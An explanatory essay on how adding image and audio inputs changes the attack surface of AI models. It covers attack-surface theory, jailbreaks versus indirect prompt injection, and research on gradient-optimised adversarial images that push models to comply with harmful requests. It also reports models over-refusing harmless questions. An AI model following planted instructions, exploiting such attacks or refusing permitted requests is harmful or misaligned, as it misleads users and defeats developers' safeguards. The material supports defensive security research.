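# Security risks of adding input modalities to AI models

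## What is an input modality, and how does an attacker use one?

An input modality is a kind of data that an AI model accepts. The first widely used large language models took only text. Many current ones also take images, audio or video, and people use them to read scanned documents, transcribe meetings and operate software from screenshots. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) lists more than forty multimodal models from late 2023 onward, most of which accept images.

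Much of that material comes from someone other than the user, and some of it may be hostile. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write that multimodal models have a larger attack surface than text-only ones, meaning more points at which an attacker can get something into the system or out of it. This claim is common and plausible. To test it, or to compare this increase in attack surface with the increase from letting a model send email or run code, we need to know something about what happens to a picture or recording between the user's phone and the model's answer.

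### From upload to answer

Suppose a traveller uploads a photograph of a museum noticeboard, together with a ten-second voice clip in which she asks when the museum closes.

The photograph arrives as a compressed file, and ordinary software has to decode it into a grid of pixels before any model runs. OpenAI accepts PNG, JPEG, WEBP and non-animated GIF files. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepts the same formats but uses only the first frame of an animation. Decoders are complicated programs, and an attacker can target them directly. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models on a server. An invalid image caused vLLM to return an error message that disclosed a memory address. An attacker could combine this leak with a second flaw in an image decoder to run code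 on the server. The maintainers have since fixed the fault. Such an attack doesn't involve the language model, but it is still a risk of accepting images, because a text-only service doesn't expose an image decoder.

The service then resizes any picture that is too large. According to *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude processes a picture in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and models on the standard tier are limited to 1,568 patches per picture. A photograph of 1920 by 1080 pixels exceeds that limit, so the service shrinks it to 1456 by 819 and pads the edges, which makes 1,560 patches. (Models on the high-resolution tier take the same photograph at full size.) The model therefore works from a different picture than the one the traveller sees. The difference is usually harmless, but a person who checks an image for safety may not be checking what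 the model will process.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes the remaining steps. An encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a sound into vectors (lists of numbers), divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 patches, and a further step reduces these by a factor of four, leaving 256 vectors. A small network called a projector then converts the vectors into the form the language model uses to represent tokens, the words and word fragments of ordinary text.

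The voice clip goes through similar steps. NVIDIA's software resamples it to 16,000 measurements a second on a single channel, computes a spectrogram (a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time) and encodes that into about 12.5 vectors per second, or 125 for the traveller's clip. Gemini models also receive a downsampled single channel, at 32 tokens per second, according to Google's *Audio understanding*. Google adds that Gemini recognises birdsong and sirens, so the audio input carries more than speech.

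NVIDIA's system then places the vectors for picture, sound and text in one sequence, and the language model writes its answer from the whole of it, one token at a time. Jain and colleagues put the general scheme in three equations:

$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1,\dots,Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Here $X_i$ is the input in modality $i$, $E_i$ is its encoder, $f_{\text{fuse}}$ is the fusion step that combines the modalities, and $g$ is the part that produces the output $Y$. An attacker who alters one $X_i$ may be able to disrupt any later stage.

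### Three designs

A developer can attach an encoder to an existing language model. NVIDIA did this with vision and audio encoders that also already existed. Its engineers first trained only the vision projector, then the language model and vision encoder together, and in later stages every part on all modalities at once. So the language model in such a system may have changed a lot since the encoder was attached.

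The alternative is to train one model on several modalities jointly. In *Dynin-Omni* (2026), an image tokenizer replaces each small region of a picture with the nearest of 8,192 standard codes. These codes share one vocabulary with text and speech tokens, and a single network processes them all. An and colleagues call this early fusion, and they call assembling a model from finished parts late fusion. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), early-fusion models consistently performed better than late-fusion ones, though the gap shrank with scale. That comparison measured ability and did not involve attacks.

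*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) listed the question of whether the joint design is safer as open. Jain and colleagues have since argued that the designs may differ in safety because an encoder trained separately on images can inherit weaknesses from the image models it came from. The argument is reasonable but hard to apply, because even *Dynin-Omni* uses an existing image tokenizer. The labels are also applied inconsistently. An and colleagues count NVIDIA's model among the "native" ones and describe its architecture as unified, while NVIDIA describes separate encoders joined by projectors. Anyone claiming that native models resist attacks better or worse would need to check which components each model uses.

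The remaining design converts everything to text first. A speech recogniser transcribes the traveller's clip, and an ordinary language model reads the transcript. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes this design as still widely adopted, although it discards acoustic information, such as the speaker's identity, that a model taking sound directly retains. But the intermediate text is useful to security engineers because they can inspect it. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends a chain of speech recognition, text model and speech synthesis to developers who want to do this, for instance to run policy checks before the model responds. A single model that takes in and produces speech is not designed to provide this text.

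Speech models and pipelines differ less in behaviour than the diagrams suggest. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) paired three open speech models with pipelines built on the same language model. One of them, Ultravox, agreed with its pipeline almost perfectly when sorting news stories by topic (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Another, Qwen2-Audio, diverged clearly from its pipeline. Billa could also read the transcript out of speech models' internal states. With background chatter added, the pipelines held up better than the speech models on most of the tests. The results show that some speech models work much like transcribers, but the tests used ordinary noise rather than sound made by an attacker, so they do not show that a transcript filter would catch what an attacker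 hides in the sound.

### Two kinds of attacker

The attacker may be the user, who wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. An input that gets the model to give that answer is called a jailbreak. This attacker controls the entire request, including the text and any pictures or recordings, and can see each reply and try again as often as the service allows. Any resulting harm usually falls on other people.

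In the other case, called indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker is a third party who planted something in the material that the model reads. The attacker might control one web page, one advertisement in a screenshot or, in the traveller's case, one sheet of paper on the noticeboard. He normally does not choose the question, may never see the answer, and has to guess what else the model will read. He has less control than the jailbreaker, but he can reach innocent users, and the model might do for him anything it can do for them.

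Anwar and colleagues distinguish another variant, direct prompt injection, in which the user circumvents restrictions set by the app's maker rather than the model's maker. This changes little about how a picture or recording reaches the model, since the user still controls the whole request. NIST, the US standards institute, also lists direct and indirect injection separately in its 2025 taxonomy. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

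Either attacker can use the same picture, so a test that reports only "image attacks" leaves out which attacker it covers. A filter for forbidden requests may stop the jailbreaker but miss the sheet of paper, because the text on it contains no forbidden request. The text may only tell the model to do something that the user did not want.

### Adversarial examples, access and transfer

Writing words on a noticeboard requires no mathematics. An adversarial example does: the attacker uses optimisation to alter an input so that the model misbehaves, often with changes that people do not notice. The idea dates from 2014, when researchers found that tiny changes to the pixels of photographs could make an image classifier label all of them as ostriches. In the notation used above, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

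$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(F(X+\delta),\, Y_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

where $F$ is the model, $Y_{\text{target}}$ the output the attacker wants, $L$ a measure of how far the model is from producing it, and $\epsilon$ a limit on the size of the change. A small $\epsilon$ keeps the altered picture looking like the original.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about images. Given a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to proceed, the model answered "stop". The testers changed only the image's pixels, and the answer became "go". They then got it to answer "eject". A traditional classifier with two categories could not have produced that word, and a designer who planned for two answers would have had no rule for handling it.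 The testers could inspect the whole model and knew the question in advance, which made the attack easier. When they confined the changes to a small patch, as a sticker would, the attack became so sensitive to placement and lighting that they thought it unlikely to work on a real street.

That demonstration was a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker had access to the model's weights. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and improve the picture step by step. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Jain and colleagues describe two usual methods. The attacker can query the model many times and infer what helps, or build the attack on a model whose weights they have and hope that it also works on the target. When an attack built on one model works on another, it is said to transfer. Transfer is why a flaw in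 an open model may matter to users of a closed one. Anwar and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers often observed transfer but could not predict when it would occur.

Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box access, 4 partial knowledge, and 9 a mix of these. Images or video appear in 58 of the studies and audio in only 9, so claims about audio attacks rest on fewer experiments. The survey excludes work that wasn't peer reviewed, so it probably undercounts the newest results, but the gap between visual and audio studies is too large for that to explain.

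Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal under a stated test. The rate depends heavily on how the test defines success and counts attempts. Suppose a tester sends each of 40 forbidden requests with five different altered images, for 200 attempts in all. The model doesn't refuse in 120 of its replies. Only 70 of those address the request, while the rest are vague or off topic, and only 24 contain correct and usable information. The tester can report a success rate of 60%, 35% or 12%, depending on which replies she counts. If the 24 usable replies are spread over 15 of the 40 requests, she can also report that the attack succeeded on 37.5% of requests within five tries.

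These figures are all accurate, but two rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used the same criterion for success and the same number of tries. Anwar and colleagues found that the criteria varied in the literature up to 2024. Some papers counted a reply as a success if it began with a set phrase of agreement, one used an automatic classifier, and in another the researchers judged the replies by hand.

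### No firm boundary between instructions and data

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. When a customer types her name into a well-built web shop, for example, the database treats whatever she types as data, never as a command. Language models lack this separation. Anwar and colleagues explain that the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the document to be summarised all reach the model as tokens in one input, and any of those tokens can in principle influence all of the output. A user can therefore sometimes override the developer's instructions or get the model to reveal them, and a third party's text can override the user's instructions.

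Developers can mark which parts of the input are data and train the model not to follow instructions found there. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues doubted that this would generalise reliably. The marks are themselves part of the input, and how well the model distinguishes data from instructions by using them depends on its training. A model may not obey every planted instruction, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does, and training can lower the rate. In 2026, Jain and colleagues still traced prompt injection to the same source, the ability to follow instructions that makes these models useful.

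Anwar and colleagues were writing mainly about text, but their argument applies to anything a developer converts into the model's input. The vectors for the noticeboard are in the same sequence as those for the traveller's question. If someone has pinned up a sheet telling AI systems to send visitors to a different address, the model has to judge from the content alone whether to report that instruction or obey it. A second voice in the background of her clip creates the same problem, even if the clip is transcribed first, because the recogniser may include that voice's words in the transcript, where they are text like any other. The problem can also arise when the user hasn't uploaded a photograph. Anthropic's service converts the pages of a PDF into images before Claude processes them, so a contract or an invoice can include a stranger's pictures.

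## Does every added modality widen the attack surface?

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) were early to make this claim, in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They used optimisation to alter an image until it jailbroke an open model, and got the same effect on two others. They argued that adding images to text "inherently expands the vulnerability surfaces", because an attacker can make tiny changes to the many values that make up an image. They tested only images, but conjectured that similar attacks exist for audio, heat maps, depth maps and lidar (laser distance measurements).

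*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, says that additional modalities "can introduce new attack vectors" and can widen the scope of older attacks such as jailbreaks and the poisoning of training data. It adds that modalities typically differ in robustness, so an attacker can pick the weakest. Two surveys from 2026 state the claim less cautiously, without the "can". *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that additional modalities expand the attack surface by bringing their own vulnerabilities, and that attackers can also exploit the steps that map the modalities to a common representation and fuse them. Jain and colleagues (2026) likewise locate threats both in single modalities and in their interactions.

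These authors' claims differ in scope, since "inherently" covers every case and "can" covers only some. Qi and colleagues reason from how easily an attacker can alter a picture, which experiments can test, whereas Li and colleagues reason partly from the number of components an attacker can reach. Whether an extra modality must give an attacker more to work with depends partly on how "attack surface" is defined, and software engineers worked on that definition well before multimodal models existed.

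### What the definition includes

*A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) defines a system's attack surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M is the set of entry points and exit points, the pieces of code that receive data from outside the system or send data out. C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, through which outsiders reach that code. I is the set of untrusted data items, the files, cookies, database records and other stored data that the system shares with outsiders. Code that receives an outsider's data indirectly is also an entry point. For example, if a web server's login code passes a password to an authentication module, that module is an entry point too.

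Suppose the traveller's museum app took only text, and its developer now adds photographs. The code that receives uploads is a new direct entry point, and the decoder, resizing step, encoder and projector are new indirect ones. C may not change, since photographs can arrive over the same connection as text, but I grows if the service stores pictures and reads them again later. The language model was already an entry point. In designs that place all the vectors in one sequence, it also fuses them, so fusion doesn't add a separate component.

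System A has a larger attack surface than a similar system B if

$$M_A \supseteq M_B, \qquad C_A \supseteq C_B, \qquad I_A \supseteq I_B$$

and at least one of the three sets in A contains something that its counterpart in B lacks. Manadhata and his co-authors then prove that, "everything else being equal", the potential attacks on A include all those on B and at least one more. The proof is short. A still has every part of B, so any sequence of steps that is possible against B is possible against A. A also allows some sequence that uses the extra part, and no such sequence can occur in B.

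By this definition, the app with photographs has the larger attack surface. But the result is weaker than it sounds, because a "potential attack" here is any sequence of events in which the system receives input or produces output, including a traveller asking when the museum closes. The theorem shows only that photographs add possible interactions, none of which has to be harmful.

The definition also leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If a developer retires a speech recogniser and lets the model take sound directly, the new version loses the recogniser and gains an audio encoder. Neither version contains everything in the other, so neither has the larger surface in this sense. Comparing them requires some way of weighing the parts.

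Simply counting them would mislead, according to Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, because code that runs with an administrator's privileges is worth more to an attacker than code that runs without them. They weight each part by a ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{damage potential}}{\text{effort}}$$

Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using a part of the system. For code, it is estimated from the code's privileges. Effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use that part. A system's attack surface is measured by dividing each part's damage potential by its effort and adding up the ratios separately for M, C and I. A photo upload open to the public takes very little effort to use, so its ratio depends mostly on what the system behind it can do.

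The researchers applied the method to two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. They found direct entry points by searching the code for standard input functions, but had no tool to trace indirect ones automatically, and they describe their totals as underestimates. The same search on an AI service would find the upload code but could easily miss the encoder and the language model, both of which the attack by Qi and colleagues exploits.

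### The argument and its premises

To show that an attacker will *succeed* more often, the claim needs an argument about successful attacks. It has four premises:

1. The new system still accepts every input that the old one accepted.
2. It also accepts a new kind of input that an attacker can influence.
3. It responds to the old inputs as it did before.
4. The attacker can choose which input to use.

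Let $S$ be the set of goals an attacker could achieve through text, and $N$ the set he can achieve through the new modality. If all four premises hold, adding the modality takes him from $S$ to $S \cup N$, which cannot be smaller than $S$. It is larger only if $N$ contains a goal he couldn't already reach through text, so the argument proves only that the attacker is no worse off.

Adding a modality usually leaves the old inputs in place. A developer who adds a photo button to a chat app, for example, rarely removes the text box. The exceptions are replacements, such as the retired speech recogniser.

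**An attacker can influence the new input.** If a camera is sealed inside a factory machine to photograph newly made parts, an outsider can't put anything in front of the lens. Manadhata and his co-authors informally define the attack surface as the resources "that an attacker can use", which would exclude this camera. Their formal definition would include it because it covers data from any other system in the environment. The informal definition is more useful here, but someone has to check that the input really is out of reach. A supplier might send in a marked component, or an intruder might take over the camera's software.

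The answer also depends on the attacker. An app that accepts only live photographs, with no uploads, stops a jailbreaker from submitting an image with individually altered pixels, although he can still hold a printed page up to the camera. The restriction doesn't protect against a notice that a third party has put on a wall, because the live photograph will capture it too. The conjecture about lidar and depth maps also depends on whether the attacker can supply the data, since an attacker who can't has to change the physical scene.

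The premise most likely to fail is that **behaviour on the old inputs is unchanged**. It holds if the developer freezes the language model and trains only the new parts, because a text-only request then passes through the same weights as before. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that early vision-language models worked this way. Developers later began to retrain the language model as well because it improved results.

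Lee and colleagues measured the effect of that retraining on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a small text model that its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained it further on pictures paired with text, after removing every example that a text classifier or an image classifier flagged as unsafe. The attack success rate on text-only tests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while the model's general language ability hardly changed. Part of the change was a lower tendency to refuse anything, since refusals of harmless questions that merely sound alarming also fell, from 68% to 19.6%. Adding pictures therefore made this model much easier to attack with text alone.

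In the same experiments, following the image training with a round of training on safety examples had the opposite effect. The attack success rate fell to 0.7% on both the text-only tests and the tests with images, so the model accepted images but was harder to attack through text than the text-only model it came from. However, it refused 73.2% of the harmless but alarming questions, and its average score on tests of image understanding was about 42%, against 64% without the safety training. Mixing the safety examples into the image training preserved the image-understanding score but left the text-only attack rate at 44.8%.

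These 2024 results are for a model from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date. More recent work also suggests that the loss on text is avoidable. *GuardReasoner-Omni*, a 2026 safety filter for text, images, video and audio, scored an average of 92.42% on detecting harmful prompts with images, compared with 76.13% for an earlier vision-language filter of the same size. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) concludes that accepting more modalities did not make the filter worse on text and images. But the two filters may differ in more than the modalities they accept, and filtering is a narrower task than chat.

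None of this contradicts the theorem, which applies only when everything else is equal. Lee and colleagues could have given the text-only model extra safety training too, and it might then have done even better. Two releases of a commercial model rarely differ only in whether they accept images, so a customer who wants to know whether the release that accepts them is easier to attack needs attack success rates for both releases, on text as well as on images. The theorem applies much more directly when a developer is deciding whether to switch on image input in a finished model, because the weights can be held constant.

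Attaching a picture can change how a model responds to the same words, even when its weights are fixed. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports tests in which researchers sent sets of 100 harmless prompts with and without a blank image. The blank image made no difference to refusals on neutral instructions, but substantially increased them on harmless prompts about sensitive-sounding topics. Honest users with questions about a picture can't avoid this extra caution, whereas a jailbreaker can leave the image off.

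A jailbreaker writes the whole request, so he can send the same forbidden question as text, an image or speech and keep whichever works. This choice helps him because models differ in which modality is their weakest. In *Beyond Text* (2025), models that never complied with a set of harmful requests in text complied 74% of the time when the same content arrived as sound or pictures. Llama-4 was weak against images and robust against audio, and Gemini was the reverse. *SafeMT* (2025) found that every model it tested except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision was safer on text-only questions than on questions with images.

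Other tests point the other way. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), where the requests combined words and pictures, attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time on average when the words expressed the harmful intent, and nearly 15 percentage points less often when the picture did. The stronger models in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) were more alert to danger when they could see it in an image than when they read a description of it. Refusals vary from model to model too. The regression coefficients in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) imply that GPT-5's odds of giving a default refusal were about 2.3 times as high for text-only prompts as for prompts with images, while the odds for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were only about a third as high. (These figures concern refusals, not successful attacks.)

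The studies used different models and different ways of presenting the harm, so their rates can't be ranked. Together they suggest that no modality is the weakest in every model. Testers have to find the weakest modality for each model, and it may be text.

Evaluators should also check that the model understood the input. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) used 80 Japanese test cases to compare matched prompts with and without an image. Adding the image slightly raised the violation rate for closed models, though the increase was statistically significant only for Gemini. The rate barely changed for open models, but their replies became short non-answers. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) also describes models that failed to give a harmful reply only because they had not understood the input. A modality that looks safe for this reason could become easy to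 attack once the model understands it better.

A third party who plants instructions has much less choice of modality. Someone who can pin a sheet of paper to the museum's noticeboard can't also add a line to the traveller's typed question. The weakest modality matters to him only if he can reach it. But he had no way into the conversation when the app took only text, and the photo button gives him one.

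### How much the failures overlap

Suppose a tester tries the same 1,000 attack goals on a model through text, images and audio. Attacks succeed on 20 goals (2%) through text, 100 (10%) through images and 50 (5%) through audio. The share of goals that an attacker can achieve through at least one modality depends on how much these three sets of goals overlap.

If the failures overlap completely, every goal that fails through text or audio also fails through images, and the total is 100 goals, or 10%. If no goal fails through more than one modality, the total is 20 + 100 + 50 = 170, or 17%. If the failures are statistically independent, a goal is safe only when it holds against all three routes:

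$$1 - (1-0.02)(1-0.10)(1-0.05) = 1 - 0.8379 \approx 16.2\%$$

In general, for rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the total lies between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates (or 100%, if the sum is higher). Adding the modalities one at a time gives these totals:

| Relation between the failures | Text only | Text and images | Text, images and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 2% | 10% | 10% |
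| Independence | 2% | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| No overlap | 2% | 12% | 17% |

Images raise the total substantially in every row because they are weaker than text. Audio adds five percentage points when there is no overlap and nothing when the overlap is complete. With complete overlap, audio still introduces a new encoder and new entry points, but the attacker can achieve the same goals as before.

The true figure for a given model is probably lower than the one calculated by assuming that modalities fail independently. A single language model writes all the answers, so an attack goal that its safety training covers badly is likely to succeed through several modalities. This is only a guess, and average rates for each modality can't confirm it. To check, a tester would need to record which goals succeeded through which modality and count those that succeeded at least once.

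The success rate also depends on which routes an attacker can use and how many attempts he has. A jailbreaker with one attempt, who knows only the overall rates, would choose images and succeed 10% of the time. If he can try all three routes in turn, he succeeds at their combined rate. A tester who reported the average of the three rates, 5.7%, would understate the risk in both cases. The person with the noticeboard succeeds 10% of the time regardless of how vulnerable the model is to audio attacks.

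The arithmetic depends on the rate for text staying at 2%. If an older, text-only release had failed on 20% of the same goals, the new release would expose fewer goals despite its two added modalities, even with no overlap between modalities.

### Why more potential attacks need not mean more risk

Gipiškis and colleagues list additional modalities as a "risk source", and they define risk itself as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A list of possible attacks provides neither number. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing make a similar comparison with risk modelling, where the risk from a set of events is

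$$\sum_{e} p(e)\,C(e)$$

with $p(e)$ the probability of an event and $C(e)$ its consequences. In their metric the ratio of damage potential to effort stands in for the consequences. Because the probability that a piece of code has an exploitable flaw is hard to estimate, they set it to 1 for every piece.

That is a cautious assumption for server software, where someone may yet discover a flaw in any component. It also means that every new entry point with a positive ratio raises the score, however well built it is. A higher score after adding images is therefore not evidence that anyone has found a weakness. The researchers say that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities, but that an attacker could probably exploit any that exist with less effort and do more damage.

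They also give an example in which the metric goes wrong. One system has 1,000 entry points with a ratio of 1 each, and another has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first gets the higher score, although it is intuitively more secure. To avoid this problem, they compare only similar systems, such as successive versions of one program, where they don't expect such extremes. A score for a multimodal assistant can mislead in the same way if one input allows far more damage than the others.

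In *A Survey on Security Metrics*, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) credit Nayak and colleagues with another objection, that uninstalling security software shrinks the attack surface but does not necessarily make the system more secure. Suppose the museum app has a scanner that checks each photograph for planted instructions. The scanner is itself an entry point, because it has to decode the file and a flaw in it could let an attacker in. Deleting it would shrink the attack surface but let the planted instructions through. Whether to keep it depends on how many attacks it stops and how likely it is to have a serious flaw, and the size of the attack surface measures neither. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that an added modality could even help the defender, if the model can use it to check another input.

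Nayak and colleagues suggested counting only the part of the attack surface that attackers have used. Pendleton and colleagues consider this useful for studying past incidents but warn that attackers may later turn to parts they have so far ignored. This warning is relevant to newer modalities. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, only four specifically target video. A count based on past attacks would give video a low score, partly because so few researchers have tried to attack it.

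## Are images and sound easier to attack than text?

For an attacker who has the model's weights and uses optimisation, images are usually easier to attack than text. Most of the evidence comes from tests on small open models in 2023 and 2024. An attacker without the weights gains less, because an image optimised against one model often fails on another. Sound should be vulnerable to the same methods, but there is less evidence about it.

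The comparison leaves out jailbreaks written by hand. Anwar and colleagues noted in 2024 that optimised text attacks did not do much better than attacks made without access to the model's weights. A poor result for optimised text attacks therefore doesn't mean that text is safe.

### Why gradients work better on pixels than on words

A multimodal model calculates the probability of each possible answer from an image's pixel values. An attacker with the weights can work backwards through this calculation to find the gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the probability of the answer he wants. He changes all the values slightly in the direction that raises this probability, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

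Each change to an image can have a tiny effect because an attacker can make so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, counting red, green and blue for each pixel. Suppose that moving any one value by a single step on its scale of 0 to 255 changes the model's score for the attacker's answer by 0.0001. If the effects simply add up, moving every value one step in the direction that raises the score adds about 15, and the picture would look the same to a person. In NVIDIA's traffic-light test, "stop" still scored higher than "go" after four rounds of changes, at 13.1 to 11.8. After eight rounds, "go" scored higher, at 13.3 to 9.1.

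A recording is also a long list of numbers. At 16,000 measurements a second, the traveller's ten-second clip has 160,000, slightly more than the small picture. Computing a spectrogram and encoding it both use smooth arithmetic, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the waveform and adjust it in the same way.

An attacker can't change text in tiny steps, as he can an image or a sound. The language model represents each token as a vector, and the attacker can calculate a gradient for that vector too, but following the gradient almost never leads to the vector of a real token. For example, he can't type a word that is a tenth of the way from "open" to "closed". He has to swap whole words and run the model again to see whether the swap helped. In a text of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about 320,000 ways to change a single word, and two changes that help separately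 may not help together. The better methods use the gradient to shortlist promising swaps and then test those, which is still slow.

Jain and colleagues set out the attacker's problem for any number of modalities. Their versions for different goals fit one general form:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\; J\big(F(X_1+\delta_1,\dots,X_n+\delta_n)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

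As in the earlier formula, $F$ is the model and $\epsilon_i$ limits the size of the change $\delta_i$, here with a separate limit for each modality. $J$ scores the output by the attacker's goal. If the attacker only wants a wrong answer, $J$ measures the distance from the right one. If the attacker wants a particular answer, $J$ measures closeness to that answer, and for a jailbreak it is the probability that the reply contains forbidden content. $p$ determines how the size of a change is measured. With $p = \infty$, $\epsilon_i$ limits the largest change in any single value, so every value can change slightly. With $p = 0$, it limits the number of values changed, which allows large changes to a few values, somewhat like a sticker.

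The limit $\epsilon_i$ is zero for a modality that the attacker can't change, such as the traveller's typed question in the noticeboard attack. A jailbreaker may not need a limit, since he has nobody to deceive and can submit a picture that looks like noise. The limit also makes less sense for text, where "adding" a change means replacing tokens or altering their vectors, and inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

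### The 2023 comparison

Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on MiniGPT-4, which attaches an image encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model whose weights stayed frozen. They collected 66 derogatory sentences $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and optimised one picture to make the model more likely to produce them:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of pictures the attacker may use. They then sent this picture along with harmful requests that had played no part in the optimisation. Their text attack used the same sentences and the same objective, and it could choose 32 tokens freely, as many as the picture occupied. It needed about 12 times as much computation and still did not reach as low a loss as the picture did, even under the tightest limit.

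The researchers read ten replies to each of 40 harmful requests and counted the replies that complied. Under the tightest limit, each colour value could change by at most 16 of its 255 steps.

| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Optimised picture, tightest limit | Optimised picture, no limit | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
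| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The unlimited picture was the most effective attack in every row. The text attack beat the tightly limited picture on disinformation, but on violence the text attack made the model comply less often than it did with no attack. MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and violence when they came with an ordinary picture (first column), so its safety training was weak to begin with.

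In a larger automated test, the share of replies with at least one toxic attribute rose from 34.8% with an ordinary picture to 66.0% with one that the attack could alter without limit. The text attack reached 54.8%, about the same as the 53.6% for a picture with tightly limited changes. Stronger safety training didn't remove the weakness. An optimised picture still raised the toxic share from 9.2% to 52.3% on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2, which had stronger safety training. On MiniGPT-4, purifying the pictures before they reached the model undid much of the effect.

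All these models are now old. Qi and colleagues also cautioned that no theory guarantees that images are easier to attack, and that better search methods for text might narrow the gap.

### What the size of the input space shows

They expected images to be easier to attack than text partly because images have far more possible values. A 224-by-224-pixel image takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 and has about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible values, while a 32-word text from a 10,000-word vocabulary has at most $10^{128}$.

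The arithmetic is right, but the counts alone don't show that images are easier to attack. An attacker needs an input that works and a practical way to find it, and the number of possible inputs measures neither. A text of about 90,600 words from the same vocabulary has as many possible values as the picture. Many current models accept texts that long, but the attacker would still have to search for a working text word by word.

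Many different pictures also become identical before they reach the model, because the resizing step described earlier removes more than 40% of the pixels from a 1920 by 1080 photograph. A higher-resolution camera increases the number of possible uploads but gives the attacker nothing new if the service shrinks them all to the same size. The smoothness of the path from pixels to answer is a stronger argument than the number of possible pictures, and researchers can test it directly by running the attacks.

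### Weak models or weak search?

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked whether text attacks failed because models resisted them or because the methods for finding attacks were poor. The better of the two text methods they tried on Vicuna produced a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of tests. Optimised images produced such phrases in every test on four models with attached image encoders, including some built on Vicuna.

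Carlini and colleagues then built tests with known solutions. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, an older and easier target, produce a token that otherwise had a probability of about one in a million. They then tested whether each text attack could find any text with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of the tests, and only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Failed text attacks were therefore poor evidence that a model was safe. The researchers conjectured that a better search would find text that jailbreaks models as pictures do.

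In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attack that tried to pass off one picture as another succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when it could make larger changes to the image. On Phi-3.5-Vision, it succeeded only about 2% of the time at every limit on the size of the changes. Phi may be unusually robust, or this attack may be poorly suited to it. Finding out which would require testing attacks designed for Phi.

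GCG, published soon after the work of Qi and colleagues, improved text search by using gradients to propose many word swaps at each step and keeping the best. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) compared it with optimised pictures on Chameleon, an open model from Meta, in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. Pictures jailbroke the model on 71.3% of 80 harmful requests and GCG on 63.8%, a difference of six requests. With no attack, the rate was 2.5%. The researchers estimated that a successful text attack needed about 2.7 times as much computation as a successful picture, far less than the factor of 12 a year earlier.

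Even this small advantage depended on the researchers replacing a gradient-blocking step in Chameleon with a smooth approximation. With the original step restored, their best pictures succeeded on 47.5% of the requests, fewer than GCG did. When the attacker wanted one input that would work for many requests, the best picture succeeded on 72.5% of them and the best text on 50.0%, though again with the approximation in place. So the gap had narrowed by late 2024, at least on this model, and for some purposes it had reversed. An unknown part of the change comes from differences in the models and tests.

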